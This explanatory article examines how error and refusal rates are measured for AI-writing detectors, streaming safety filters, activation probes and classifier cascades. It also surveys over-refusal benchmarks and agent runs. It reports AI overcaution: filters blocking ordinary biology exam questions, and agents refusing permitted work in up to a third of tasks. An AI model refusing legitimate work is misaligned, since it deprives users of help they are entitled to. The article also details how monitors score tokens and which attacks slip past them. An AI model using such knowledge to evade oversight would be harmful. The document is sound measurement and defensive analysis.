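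Chechitelli explains the sentence figure as a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence might be human-written. The denominator is the highlighted sentences, whereas the usual false positive rate is a share of all human-written sentences. The corresponding precision is 96%, so on average one in 25 highlighted sentences is human-written. A teacher who mistook the figure for a usual false positive rate would expect the detector to highlight two sentences in an honest essay of 50, and might dismiss two highlights as normal error.

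Even this average may not apply to an essay that a student wrote without AI, where every highlight is wrong. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to actual AI writing and another 26% were two sentences away. At least 80% of the errors therefore occurred in documents that contained AI writing.

The document figure is ambiguous. Chechitelli describes the error as identifying fully human-written text as AI-generated, which suggests a share of human-written papers, but the claim covers only "documents with 20% or more AI writing", which suggests a share of flagged papers. The difference is large at Turnitin's scale. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023) reports that the detector reviewed over 65 million papers by the end of June and flagged 10.3% of them,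 or about 6.7 million, as at least 20% AI-written. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers, up to 590,000 of the flagged papers, or about 9%, were human-written. If instead 1% of the flagged papers were human-written, the number is 67,000.

An error rate of "less than 1%" is the chance that an accused student is innocent only if it is a share of flagged papers, though a teacher could easily read it that way regardless. If it is a share of honest papers, the chance also depends on how many students use AI, as Bruff explains in *The paradox of the false positive*. Suppose two students in a class of 100 hand in AI-written essays and the detector catches both. At a 1% rate, it also flags about one of the 98 honest students, so about one in three accusations is false.

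Turnitin's 1% false positive rate for documents excludes papers with scores under 20%. According to K-12 Dive, Turnitin found more false positives among those papers but did not disclose the rate, and decided to mark such scores with an asterisk. *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*, a Washington Post column, also noted that the rate was missing. A teacher therefore can't apply the 1% figure to a paper with a score of 15%.

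### One flag or many

Turnitin's error rate is lower for documents than for sentences, even though a document gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. The two rates can't be compared directly because their denominators differ, but the 20% threshold would lower the document rate in any case. Suppose a detector wrongly highlights 4% of human-written sentences, each independently. In a human-written essay of 50 sentences, the compounding formula gives an 87% chance of at least one highlight. The chance of ten or more, which is 20% of the essay, is about 1 in 40,000.

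Whether a larger unit raises or lowers the error rate thus depends on how many flags it takes to trigger the consequence. If one flag is enough, larger units have higher rates, or at least no lower ones when all units are the same size. An operator has to investigate a single alarm, and a single phantom pedestrian may make a car brake. If the consequence requires many flags, the rate for the larger unit can be far lower than the rate for its parts. The general formula for at least k flags among n items, each with probability p of a flag, is:

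Probability of at least k flags = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. With k = 1, the sum has a single term and the expression becomes the compounding formula.

This protection depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the detector's average error rate is still 4%, but 1% of students write in a style that makes it highlight 30% of their sentences. Such a student has a 96% chance of getting ten or more highlights in a 50-sentence essay. The rate of false accusations across all honest essays rises from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 100, and nearly all of them fall on these students.

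AI companies use both kinds of rule. One flag can stop a chatbot's reply, while OpenAI restricts accounts only after activity crosses certain thresholds. The table shows how a threshold affects two invented users, an ordinary user and a virologist, who each have 2,000 harmless exchanges in a year. The filter wrongly flags 0.05% of the ordinary user's exchanges and 1% of the virologist's, and each user's flags are independent of one another.

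| Flags needed for a restriction | Ordinary user | Virologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 99.5% |

If one user in 1,000 resembles the virologist, a threshold of ten flags wrongly restricts about one user in 1,000. A company that considered only the ordinary user could announce that wrongful restrictions are almost impossible at that threshold. To find the actual rate, it would need the distribution of flags across harmless users, because the average rate per exchange barely changes when a few virologists join.

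A threshold can be a share of the unit, like Turnitin's 20%, or a fixed number of flags. With independent errors at 4% per sentence, lengthening an essay from 50 to 100 sentences lowers the chance of reaching 20% from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 375 million. With a fixed number, the chance rises as the unit grows. If the ordinary user's flags never expired, the chance of collecting ten would grow from 1 in 9 million after one year to 54% after ten years. Someone who used the chatbot ten times as much would reach 54% in one year.

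## From token scores to a decision about a whole exchange

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the finished text acts too late. Streaming filters therefore score the unfinished reply repeatedly, often at every token. For the user, the reply either finishes or stops. The rule that turns hundreds of scores into this one decision can affect the number of false alarms as much as the quality of the scores does.

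The simplest rule stops the reply as soon as one score reaches the threshold. If s(1) to s(n) are the scores after each of the reply's n tokens, the filter stops the reply when:

max(s(1), s(2), …, s(n)) ≥ threshold

Researchers often test streaming filters by the same rule. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several of them, counts an example as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time.

A reply's highest token score can never fall as the reply gets longer, so the risk of wrongly stopping the reply grows with each added token, just as the risk of a wrongful stop grows with each added exchange. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000 and its errors are independent, it stops 0.1% of harmless 100-token replies and 2% of harmless 2,000-token replies.

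### Why a token error rate reveals little

Errors on neighboring tokens are rarely independent, because the filter evaluates almost the same text each time. Suppose a filter checks 2,000 harmless replies of 500 tokens each and wrongly flags 1,000 of the million tokens. Its error rate per token is 0.1%, but the share of replies it stops depends on how the flagged tokens are spread across the replies.

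| Position of the flagged tokens | Replies stopped | Rate per reply |
|---|---|---|
| One token in each of 1,000 replies | 1,000 | 50% |
| Runs of 50 tokens, each in a different reply | 20 | 1% |
| Every token of two replies | 2 | 0.1% |

Some evidence suggests that long runs are common. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reads the guarded model's internal activations. In versions that carry a running summary of earlier tokens, about 93% of the samples flagged in a safety benchmark had at least 50 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5. In versions that judge each token separately, 60–69% did. Many of these samples were probably harmful, so runs of false alarms may be shorter.

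On live traffic, the token rate is even less informative. The filter stops the reply at the first flagged token, so the model never writes the rest of a run of flagged tokens. The same filter would therefore have a lower token rate when it stops replies than when it only records its decisions.

A filter can also make fewer decisions per reply. *SentGuard* (2026) checks at the end of each sentence, between the extremes of checking every token and checking only the finished reply. A 1,000-token reply with 20-token sentences then gets 50 checks instead of 1,000, and each check covers complete sentences. The filter in *PGuard* can score every tenth token. Error rates per check are therefore comparable only between filters that check equally often.

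### Qwen3Guard-Stream and the two-token rule

Some filters flag a reply only after more than one suspicious token. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an openly released filter from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels each token of a reply safe, controversial or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it flags the reply only when two consecutive tokens are controversial or unsafe, a rule engineers call debouncing. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also uses debouncing in its tests of streaming filters.

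If token errors were independent, debouncing, which here means stopping a reply only after two flagged tokens in a row, would nearly eliminate false alarms. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token reply would have a 63% chance of at least one falsely flagged token but only about a 0.1% chance of two in a row. If errors come in runs of 20 or more tokens, debouncing only delays the false alarm by one token.

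The Qwen team's training labels show why it is hard to define an error on a single token. The team started with replies that were already labeled as a whole. For each token of a harmful reply, it had several language models continue the text from that point and checked whether at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Another model then judged whether the text so far was already unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions became the boundary, and the team gave every later token the whole reply's label. A harmless closing sentence after the boundary therefore counts as harmful, and a filter that correctly passed it would be scored as wrong on every token.

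People also find it hard to agree on single tokens. To test how quickly the filter reacts, the team instead asked annotators to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In nearly 86% of 813 replies, the filter's first flag fell within that sentence. The filter's overall accuracy was about two points below that of a sister model that reads the finished text.

*PGuard* tests Qwen3Guard-Stream on text that the paper treats as benign. In a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe, the filter flagged 9.95% of user queries and 1.94% of replies in WildChat. On Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, it flagged 0.39% of queries and 0.12% of replies. Replies had the lower rate even though the filter judges a reply at every token and a query only once, at its end. This is probably because suspicious-sounding questions often get harmless answers. If a company checks both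 the query and the reply in each WildChat exchange, the filter flags between 9.95% and 11.89% of exchanges, depending on how often it flags both.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ trains its probe

The linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ also produces a score at every token, but Cunningham and colleagues train it on labels for whole exchanges. The probe's estimate after token t that the exchange is harmful is:

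p(t) = σ(W·ψ(t) + b)

Here ψ(t) is the list of the guarded model's activations at token t, and W and b are numbers the probe learns. The expression in brackets is the raw score, or logit, z(t). The function σ converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%.

Labels for whole exchanges create a problem at the start of a reply. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward 50% throughout the shared opening, because half of the exchanges that begin this way are labeled harmful. A filter should give the opening a low score because it is harmless.

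Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

Smoothed z(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

The average prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply. If 15 tokens have a logit of −5 and one jumps to +10, the probe without smoothing would put the probability of harm at nearly 100% at that token. Averaging the 16 logits gives −4.1, a probability of under 2%. In operation, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

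The other change concerns which tokens the training emphasizes. The training loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the label, gives each token this weight:

Weight of token t = exp(smoothed z(t)/τ) / sum of exp(smoothed z/τ) over all tokens

The temperature τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers used τ = 1. Suppose a harmless exchange has 100 tokens with a smoothed logit of −5 and one with +2. The +2 token gets 92% of the weight, compared with 1% in a plain average. Training therefore concentrates on the token most likely to cause a false alarm. In a harmful exchange, the same formula gives little weight to low-scoring tokens at the start, so the probe can score those tokens as harmless with almost no penalty.

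The researchers set every version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got through, so the experiments do not directly measure how many false alarms these changes remove. Smoothing and weighting each let fewer attacks through, and combining them worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Since a lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, a developer could presumably use the same improvement to refuse less instead.

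Training the probe on the highest score so far is closer to how a streaming filter decides, but it did worse than the weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this method sometimes trains poorly because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal.

The probe and the separate classifiers had equal refusal rates on WildChat, but the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often. When labels apply to whole exchanges, a mistaken flag on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange also counts as a correct detection, so the error is not measured.

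### Escalation rates and refusal rates

A cascade, in which a cheap first stage escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, adds another step between a token's score and a refusal. The share of traffic that the system refuses is:

Share refused = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges that the second stage refuses

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. The earlier one uses a separate language model for each stage. The production version uses the probe as its first stage, and its final score combines 55% of the probe's logit with 45% of the second-stage classifier's. *PGuard* reports a similar test, in which a separate reasoning model reviewed the replies to Alpaca instructions that the built-in filter had flagged.

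| Cascade | Escalated | Finally refused or blocked | Share of escalated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | about 10% of traffic | 0.036% | 1 in 280 |
| Probe, then classifier | about 5.5% of traffic | 0.05% | 1 in 110 |
| *PGuard*, then reasoning model | 0.215% of replies | 0.056% | 1 in 4 |

The ratio of first-stage flag rate to refusal rate varies from 4 to 280 across these three systems, so no fixed factor converts one to the other. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. The production version escalates about half as much traffic as the earlier cascade but has a higher refusal rate. This comparison is rough because the two cascades guarded different models and the traffic comes from different periods.

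The escalation rate mainly measures compute use. In the earlier cascade, the first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage one. With 10% of traffic escalated, the first stage accounts for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total. The probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all of the production version's compute goes to escalated exchanges.

A first stage that flags exchanges readily also protects against missed attacks. The second stage can clear a false alarm, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage passed, because it receives only flagged exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of the earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of their attack examples.

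### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Averaging token scores and taking their maximum fail in opposite ways when the text gets much longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the unit of analysis is the prompt or the conversation so far, without the model's next reply.

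The researchers used short prompts to train most of their probes and to set the thresholds. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, made by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table shows how several ways of combining token scores performed.

| How the probe combines scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
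|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum, trained with attention weights | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, with 20 scoring heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

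A plain average of token scores dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long prompt. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt gets about 0.01% of the weight, so the harmless code around it determines the result. An attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens that the probe has learned to treat as relevant, but this was not enough without training on long prompts.

The maximum avoids dilution, but a single high-scoring token anywhere in the code can trigger it. The probe with 20 heads, which are scorers working side by side, flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and more than four in five long ones. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, so the size of the problem depends on the details of the probe. The plain average flagged 1.05% of short harmless prompts, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have seen almost no difference between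 it and the 20-head maximum. Those tests would not have shown that the average misses nearly every attack in long prompts, or that the 20-head maximum blocks most long harmless prompts.

The errors grew more slowly than the compounding formula predicts for independent tokens. Under that formula, a prompt only has to be about 30 times as long for the error rate to rise from 1.88% to 43.97%. The long prompts were probably hundreds of times as long as typical short ones, so either the errors must cluster or the added code must be easier to judge than the requests.

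The probe the researchers selected for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result. Averaging smooths out isolated spikes, and taking the maximum keeps the rest of the text from diluting a high score. The probe flagged 10 of 812 long harmless prompts (1.23%). With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.3%, so the test can't show whether the probe still wrongly flags long prompts more often than short ones. Training an attention-weighted probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

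These results also depend on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. When they set the thresholds, they counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They accepted occasional flags on harmless cybersecurity requests. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of these requests when they were short and 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

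Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, in which their probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The share of prompts sent on is an upper limit on refusals in the earlier cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, but not in this one, because here the probe can flag a prompt without consulting the language model.

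### Iris Cyber Probe and labels for parts of a session

A label for a whole exchange or session doesn't identify which part was harmful. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used smaller units to train Iris Cyber Probe, a filter for Reflection AI's model Beam. Their data consists of traces, complete records of an agent's session that include user messages, reasoning and tool calls. The median test trace has about 19,000 tokens. A language model divided each trace into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk harmful or harmless.

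The probe scores every token and carries a summary of earlier tokens forward. In the tests, the highest token score in a chunk decides whether the probe flags the chunk, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the trace. Alfano and colleagues first chose separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's work, then shifted both by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 5% of benign traces in a validation set. They set this limit on traces because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

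The paper's main result is that the probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks at this setting, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. The monitor is Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that reads each chunk with the conversation before it. The 93.1% is a share of chunks, while the 5% limit is a share of traces. The test results for both units are:

| Test result at the 5% setting | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
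|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Benign chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Benign traces flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The probe's lead of 20 percentage points on chunks shrinks to 1.5 points on traces. A harmful trace contains about nine harmful chunks on average, and a monitor that misses several of them can still flag the trace. If a company ends a session at the first flag, the two monitors would catch almost the same share of harmful sessions. The probe's lead on chunks matters more if the company wants to block each harmful step and let the rest of the session continue.

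The probe also flags more benign chunks than Kimi K3, which explains at most part of its lead of 93.1% to 72.7%. The probe still scored clearly higher when the researchers compared the monitors across all false positive rates per chunk up to 10%. At a stricter setting, calibrated to flag 1% of benign traces, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

The probe flagged 10.83% of benign chunks but only 5.44% of benign traces, even though larger units usually have higher false-positive rates when one flag is enough to flag the whole unit. The two rates cover different material, because a benign trace contains no harmful chunks, while many benign chunks come from harmful traces. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in benign traces and 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful ones. These percentages imply that about half of all benign chunks came from harmful traces.

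Some of the 21.0% may be labeling errors. Alfano and colleagues looked through the flagged chunks and found many that seemed to contain harmful content the labeling model had missed. They did not change the labels or estimate how many were wrong. For someone using an agent for harmless work, the 0.80% and 5.44% are more relevant. Wholly benign traces have about 13 chunks each, so independent errors at 0.80% would affect about 10% of them. Only 5.44% were affected, which suggests that the errors cluster within traces.

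Trace-level detection rates can also hide poor timing. The first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful traces and came later in 795. It came earlier, on a chunk labeled benign, in 279 traces, and the remaining 168 had no flag. The trace-level rate counts early and late flags as successes, although a late flag may come after the agent has done some of the harmful work.

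The unit a probe is trained on affects which unit it classifies well. Alfano and colleagues trained three matched pairs of probes, with one probe in each pair trained on chunk labels and the other on a single label per trace. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 on harmful requests, while the trace-trained probe scored 0.641. On whole traces, the trace-trained probe was slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

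The 5% limit applies only to traffic like the validation set, which was deliberately difficult. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%) in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions with AI agents. That is about a tenth of the rate on the main test set. Within that test set, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic traces, 6.9% of harmless traces from deployment and 19.3% of harmless traces supplied by the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

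## Test sets of harmless prompts

The results of Iris Cyber Probe show how much a false positive rate depends on the benign set, the items that a tester treats as harmless. Some testers write prompts that look dangerous, some use ordinary material such as exam questions, and others sample real chats. A refusal rate on dangerous-looking prompts measures how often a system refuses harmless prompts because of how they look, and a rate on exam questions applies only to the subjects in the exam. Estimating how often a system refuses its users' harmless requests requires a sample of real chats, and the estimate applies only to users like those in the sample.

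Most of the tests below count every refusal by the whole system, trained refusals included.

### Prompts that look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways harmless text can resemble a dangerous request. Some use a word with a violent second meaning, as in "kill a Python process". Others place violence in a video game or ask for private details of fictional characters. The researchers also edited the questions slightly to make 200 unsafe ones, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

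The overall XSTest rate gives each of the ten question types equal weight, although real users don't ask them equally often. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 questions (6.4%), and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. Without that type, the rate would have been 1.3%. Röttger and colleagues consider such questions contrived. They also warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses but can't show that a model is well calibrated in general.

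Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of prompts for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, produce 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five milder versions. For example, a question about breaking into a house became one from someone who had lost their keys. They then used votes from three other language models to decide which versions were safe, and the final benchmark had about 80,000 prompts.

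Cui and colleagues also drew a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of the full set and 91.0% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues call the subset results amplified and consider the full set a better guide to normal use. However, every prompt in the full set was written to provoke refusals. Selecting the most-refused prompts for the subset also raises the share of any harmful prompts that the voting models missed.

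The selection also disadvantages the models whose refusals determined the hard subset. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of these models, and Mistral Large was not. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a smaller share of the full set than Mistral Large did (0.9% against 1.4%) but a larger share of the hard subset (12.7% against 9.7%).

Testers use hard sets because random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of ordinary prompts, a tester needs about 20,000 of them to see ten mistakes. If it wrongly blocks 10% of a hard set, 100 prompts are enough. Testers can therefore compare two versions of a filter with far fewer prompts by using a hard set, but they can't use the results to predict how often either version will block an ordinary user.

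These scores are out of date because companies have replaced the models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened six newer models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, or about one to seven of the 250 questions, too few to rank the models reliably. On FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%.

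On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The total was 23.6%, compared with 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus. Part of the difference arises because Claude 3 Opus helped select the prompts and Opus 5 did not.

### Exam questions and other ordinary material

Ordinary material avoids this selection because nobody wrote or chose it to provoke a refusal. In June 2026, a tester gave 120 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, to Claude Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, sent each question separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy. Claude Opus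 4.8 answered the same questions as a control.

| Subject | Tester's grouping | Fable 5 blocked | Opus 4.8 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Clearly benign | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | Clearly benign | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | Clearly benign | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Benign but adjacent | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Benign but adjacent | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
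| College medicine | Benign but adjacent | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | Flags expected | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | Flags expected | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | | **43 of 120 (36%)** | **0 of 120** |

The blocked questions include one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy stores after exercise. Because the tester asked for single-letter answers, the filter was probably reacting to the questions rather than the answers.

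The total includes 30 questions from virology and computer security, where the tester expected flags. Leaving them out hardly changes the rate, because 32 of the other 90 were flagged, which is also 36%. The choice of subjects matters much more, because half of the 120 questions come from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and few products have users who ask about those subjects half the time.

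To estimate the rate for a different mix of requests, one can weight each group's block rate by its share of traffic:

Overall block rate = (share of adjacent science × its block rate) + (share of everything else × its block rate)

Fable 5 blocked 32 of the 45 questions in the adjacent subjects, or 71%. If 3% of a product's traffic resembled these questions and the filter blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.03 × 71%, or about 2%. The rate would be 0.7% if such questions made up 1% of traffic, and 7% if they made up 10%. The probe's 36% is thus compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions, even before accounting for the different units.

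This estimate's weak point is its assumption that the filter blocks nothing else. The filter blocked none of the 45 clearly benign questions, but a true block rate of up to 6.4% would still give that result at least 5% of the time. If the filter blocked 6.4% of the remaining 97% of traffic, the overall rate would be about 8% instead of 2%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the subjects where the filter made no mistakes. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such questions without a block.

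The tester also concludes that the filter blocks high-school biology (100%) more often than virology (73%), but with only 15 questions in each subject, this is less certain than it looks from the rates. If both subjects had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The evidence that the filter blocks a great deal of high-school biology is much stronger, since 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 80%. These rates describe the filter in June 2026, and Anthropic can retune it without changing the model.

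Tests in the same field can give very different results. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about laboratory protocols, reports no refusals by Claude Opus 5 or any of three GPT-5.6 models in 1,490 attempts each. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of its 1,490 (7.1%). But *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 trials in the tier labeled benign. The two Claude results come from different versions of the model, and the 60 trials consist of only 12 prompts, each repeated five times.

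The framing of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. Across all tiers of *RefusalBench*, Amazon Nova Pro refused between 0% and 86.7% of trials, depending on which of five framings the prompts used.

### Samples of real chats

A random sample of a product's own traffic needs no reweighting, but outside researchers rarely have one. They often use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, instead. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of several of their classifiers until the classifiers refused or flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

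The 0.1% rate is therefore a design choice, not evidence that a classifier is accurate. Even a poor classifier can reach it with a high enough threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. Fixing the rate makes comparisons between classifiers fair.

The target rate is also hard to hit exactly, because the threshold depends on the few highest scores in the sample. With 10,000 chats, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.2%. Some of the blocks may also be correct, because not all chats in such a collection are harmless.

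A system tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries refused 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic, so WildChat was a reasonable guide to that traffic. It would be a worse guide for a product used by many biologists. The rate is also low partly because these classifiers cover a narrow subject. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which covers many kinds of harm, flagged almost 10% of WildChat queries in its strict mode.

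Models with jailbreak defenses can refuse ordinary prompts more often than harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the refusal rate on dangerous-looking prompts is not a reliable upper limit for ordinary ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defenses against jailbreaks on XSTest and on user queries from Open Assistant, a collection of chatbot conversations. They report that over-refusal is "consistently worse" on XSTest. This holds for many of the defenses, but their results include large exceptions. The table shows the range of full refusal rates across six small open models from 2024.

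| Defense | Open Assistant | XSTest | Models that refused more on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6–2.8% | 0.4–8.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Self-Exam (the model checks its own answer) | 3.2–5.9% | 4.8–21.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Self-Defend (the model first examines the request) | 4.4–67.7% | 17.2–80.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Retokenization (the system splits words differently) | 11.1–40.2% | 12.9–30.1% | 3 of 6 |
| Perplexity filter | 42.9–44.9% | 11.6–20.4% | 0 of 6 |

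A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. XSTest consists of short, simple English questions, which are easy to predict, while real messages probably vary more in language and format. The filter's refusal rate on XSTest was less than half its rate on Open Assistant, so a developer who tested it only on XSTest would have expected too few refusals. Zhang and colleagues recommend such filters for general-purpose assistants because they take little compute and preserve accuracy on other benchmarks. But a filter that refuses more than 40% of ordinary requests would be unusable in such an assistant.

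### How testers detect a refusal

Every refusal rate also depends on how the tester recognizes a refusal. The simplest method searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Another uses a second language model, called a judge, to classify the reply. People can also read and classify the replies, which takes longest. Röttger and colleagues tried all three methods on the safe questions in XSTest. They separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model both declines and answers.

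| Model (2023) | Human readers, full + partial | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge, full + partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% + 5.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 26.8% | 12.4% + 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 13.2% | 6.4% + 0% |

The refusal rate of the first Llama 2 version ranges from 30.4% to 59.6%, depending on the method and on whether partial refusals count. Phrase matching found fewer refusals than the human readers for Llama 2 but more for GPT-4, so no constant correction would fix its counts. One of its false alarms was a reply about a dead hamster that opened with "I'm sorry to hear". The judge missed most partial refusals. All three methods still ranked the models in the same order, which suggests a crude method can be good enough for comparing models whose refusal rates are far apart.

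Partial refusals also lack a common definition. Röttger and colleagues accept a reply that says a question about a fictional character's private details has no sensible answer. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues count a reply as a partial refusal if the model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number. Nearly identical replies could therefore raise the refusal rate on one test but not on the other.

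Current tests mostly use judges. In the August 2026 screen, Jordan counted a refusal only if two judges from different companies agreed, which gives a lower rate than accepting either judge's verdict. A human checked 100 replies and, where the two judges agreed, reached the same verdict 91% of the time. The 9% disagreement makes little difference when models refuse 40% of prompts, but it is larger than any XSTest refusal rate in the screen. Disagreements may be rarer on XSTest's simple questions.

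Blocks by a separate filter need to be counted separately, because there may be no reply for a judge to read. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested 16 models on the same 200 prompts. It reports such blocks on 9.5% of prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and none for the open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. A tester who treated blocks as technical failures and dropped them would report a refusal rate of about 7.5% for Opus 5 on OR-Bench's hard subset instead of 23.6%.

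Some papers combine refusal rates from several sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages the rates on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, giving each benchmark equal weight. This average can track changes during training, but it doesn't give the refusal rate for any group of users. It also isn't comparable with scores on the original sets, which contain different numbers of prompts.

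### Conversations and agent runs

A single-prompt set asks each question in a new conversation. A model that passes such a test can still refuse often during a long task. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with agents that use tools to carry out office, finance and software tasks for a simulated user. Runs average 14.7 turns, and each gets one outcome. The outcome is over-refusal if the agent refused or restricted permitted work enough to prevent or seriously impair the task.

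The over-refusal rate ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3, with 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also in Jordan's screen, where no model refused more than 2.8% of XSTest. Both results could be right. If an agent wrongly refused 2.8% of turns at random and one refusal were enough to spoil a run, 34% of runs would be spoiled (1 − 0.972^14.7). The tasks differ too much from XSTest to tell how much of the gap is due to compounding.

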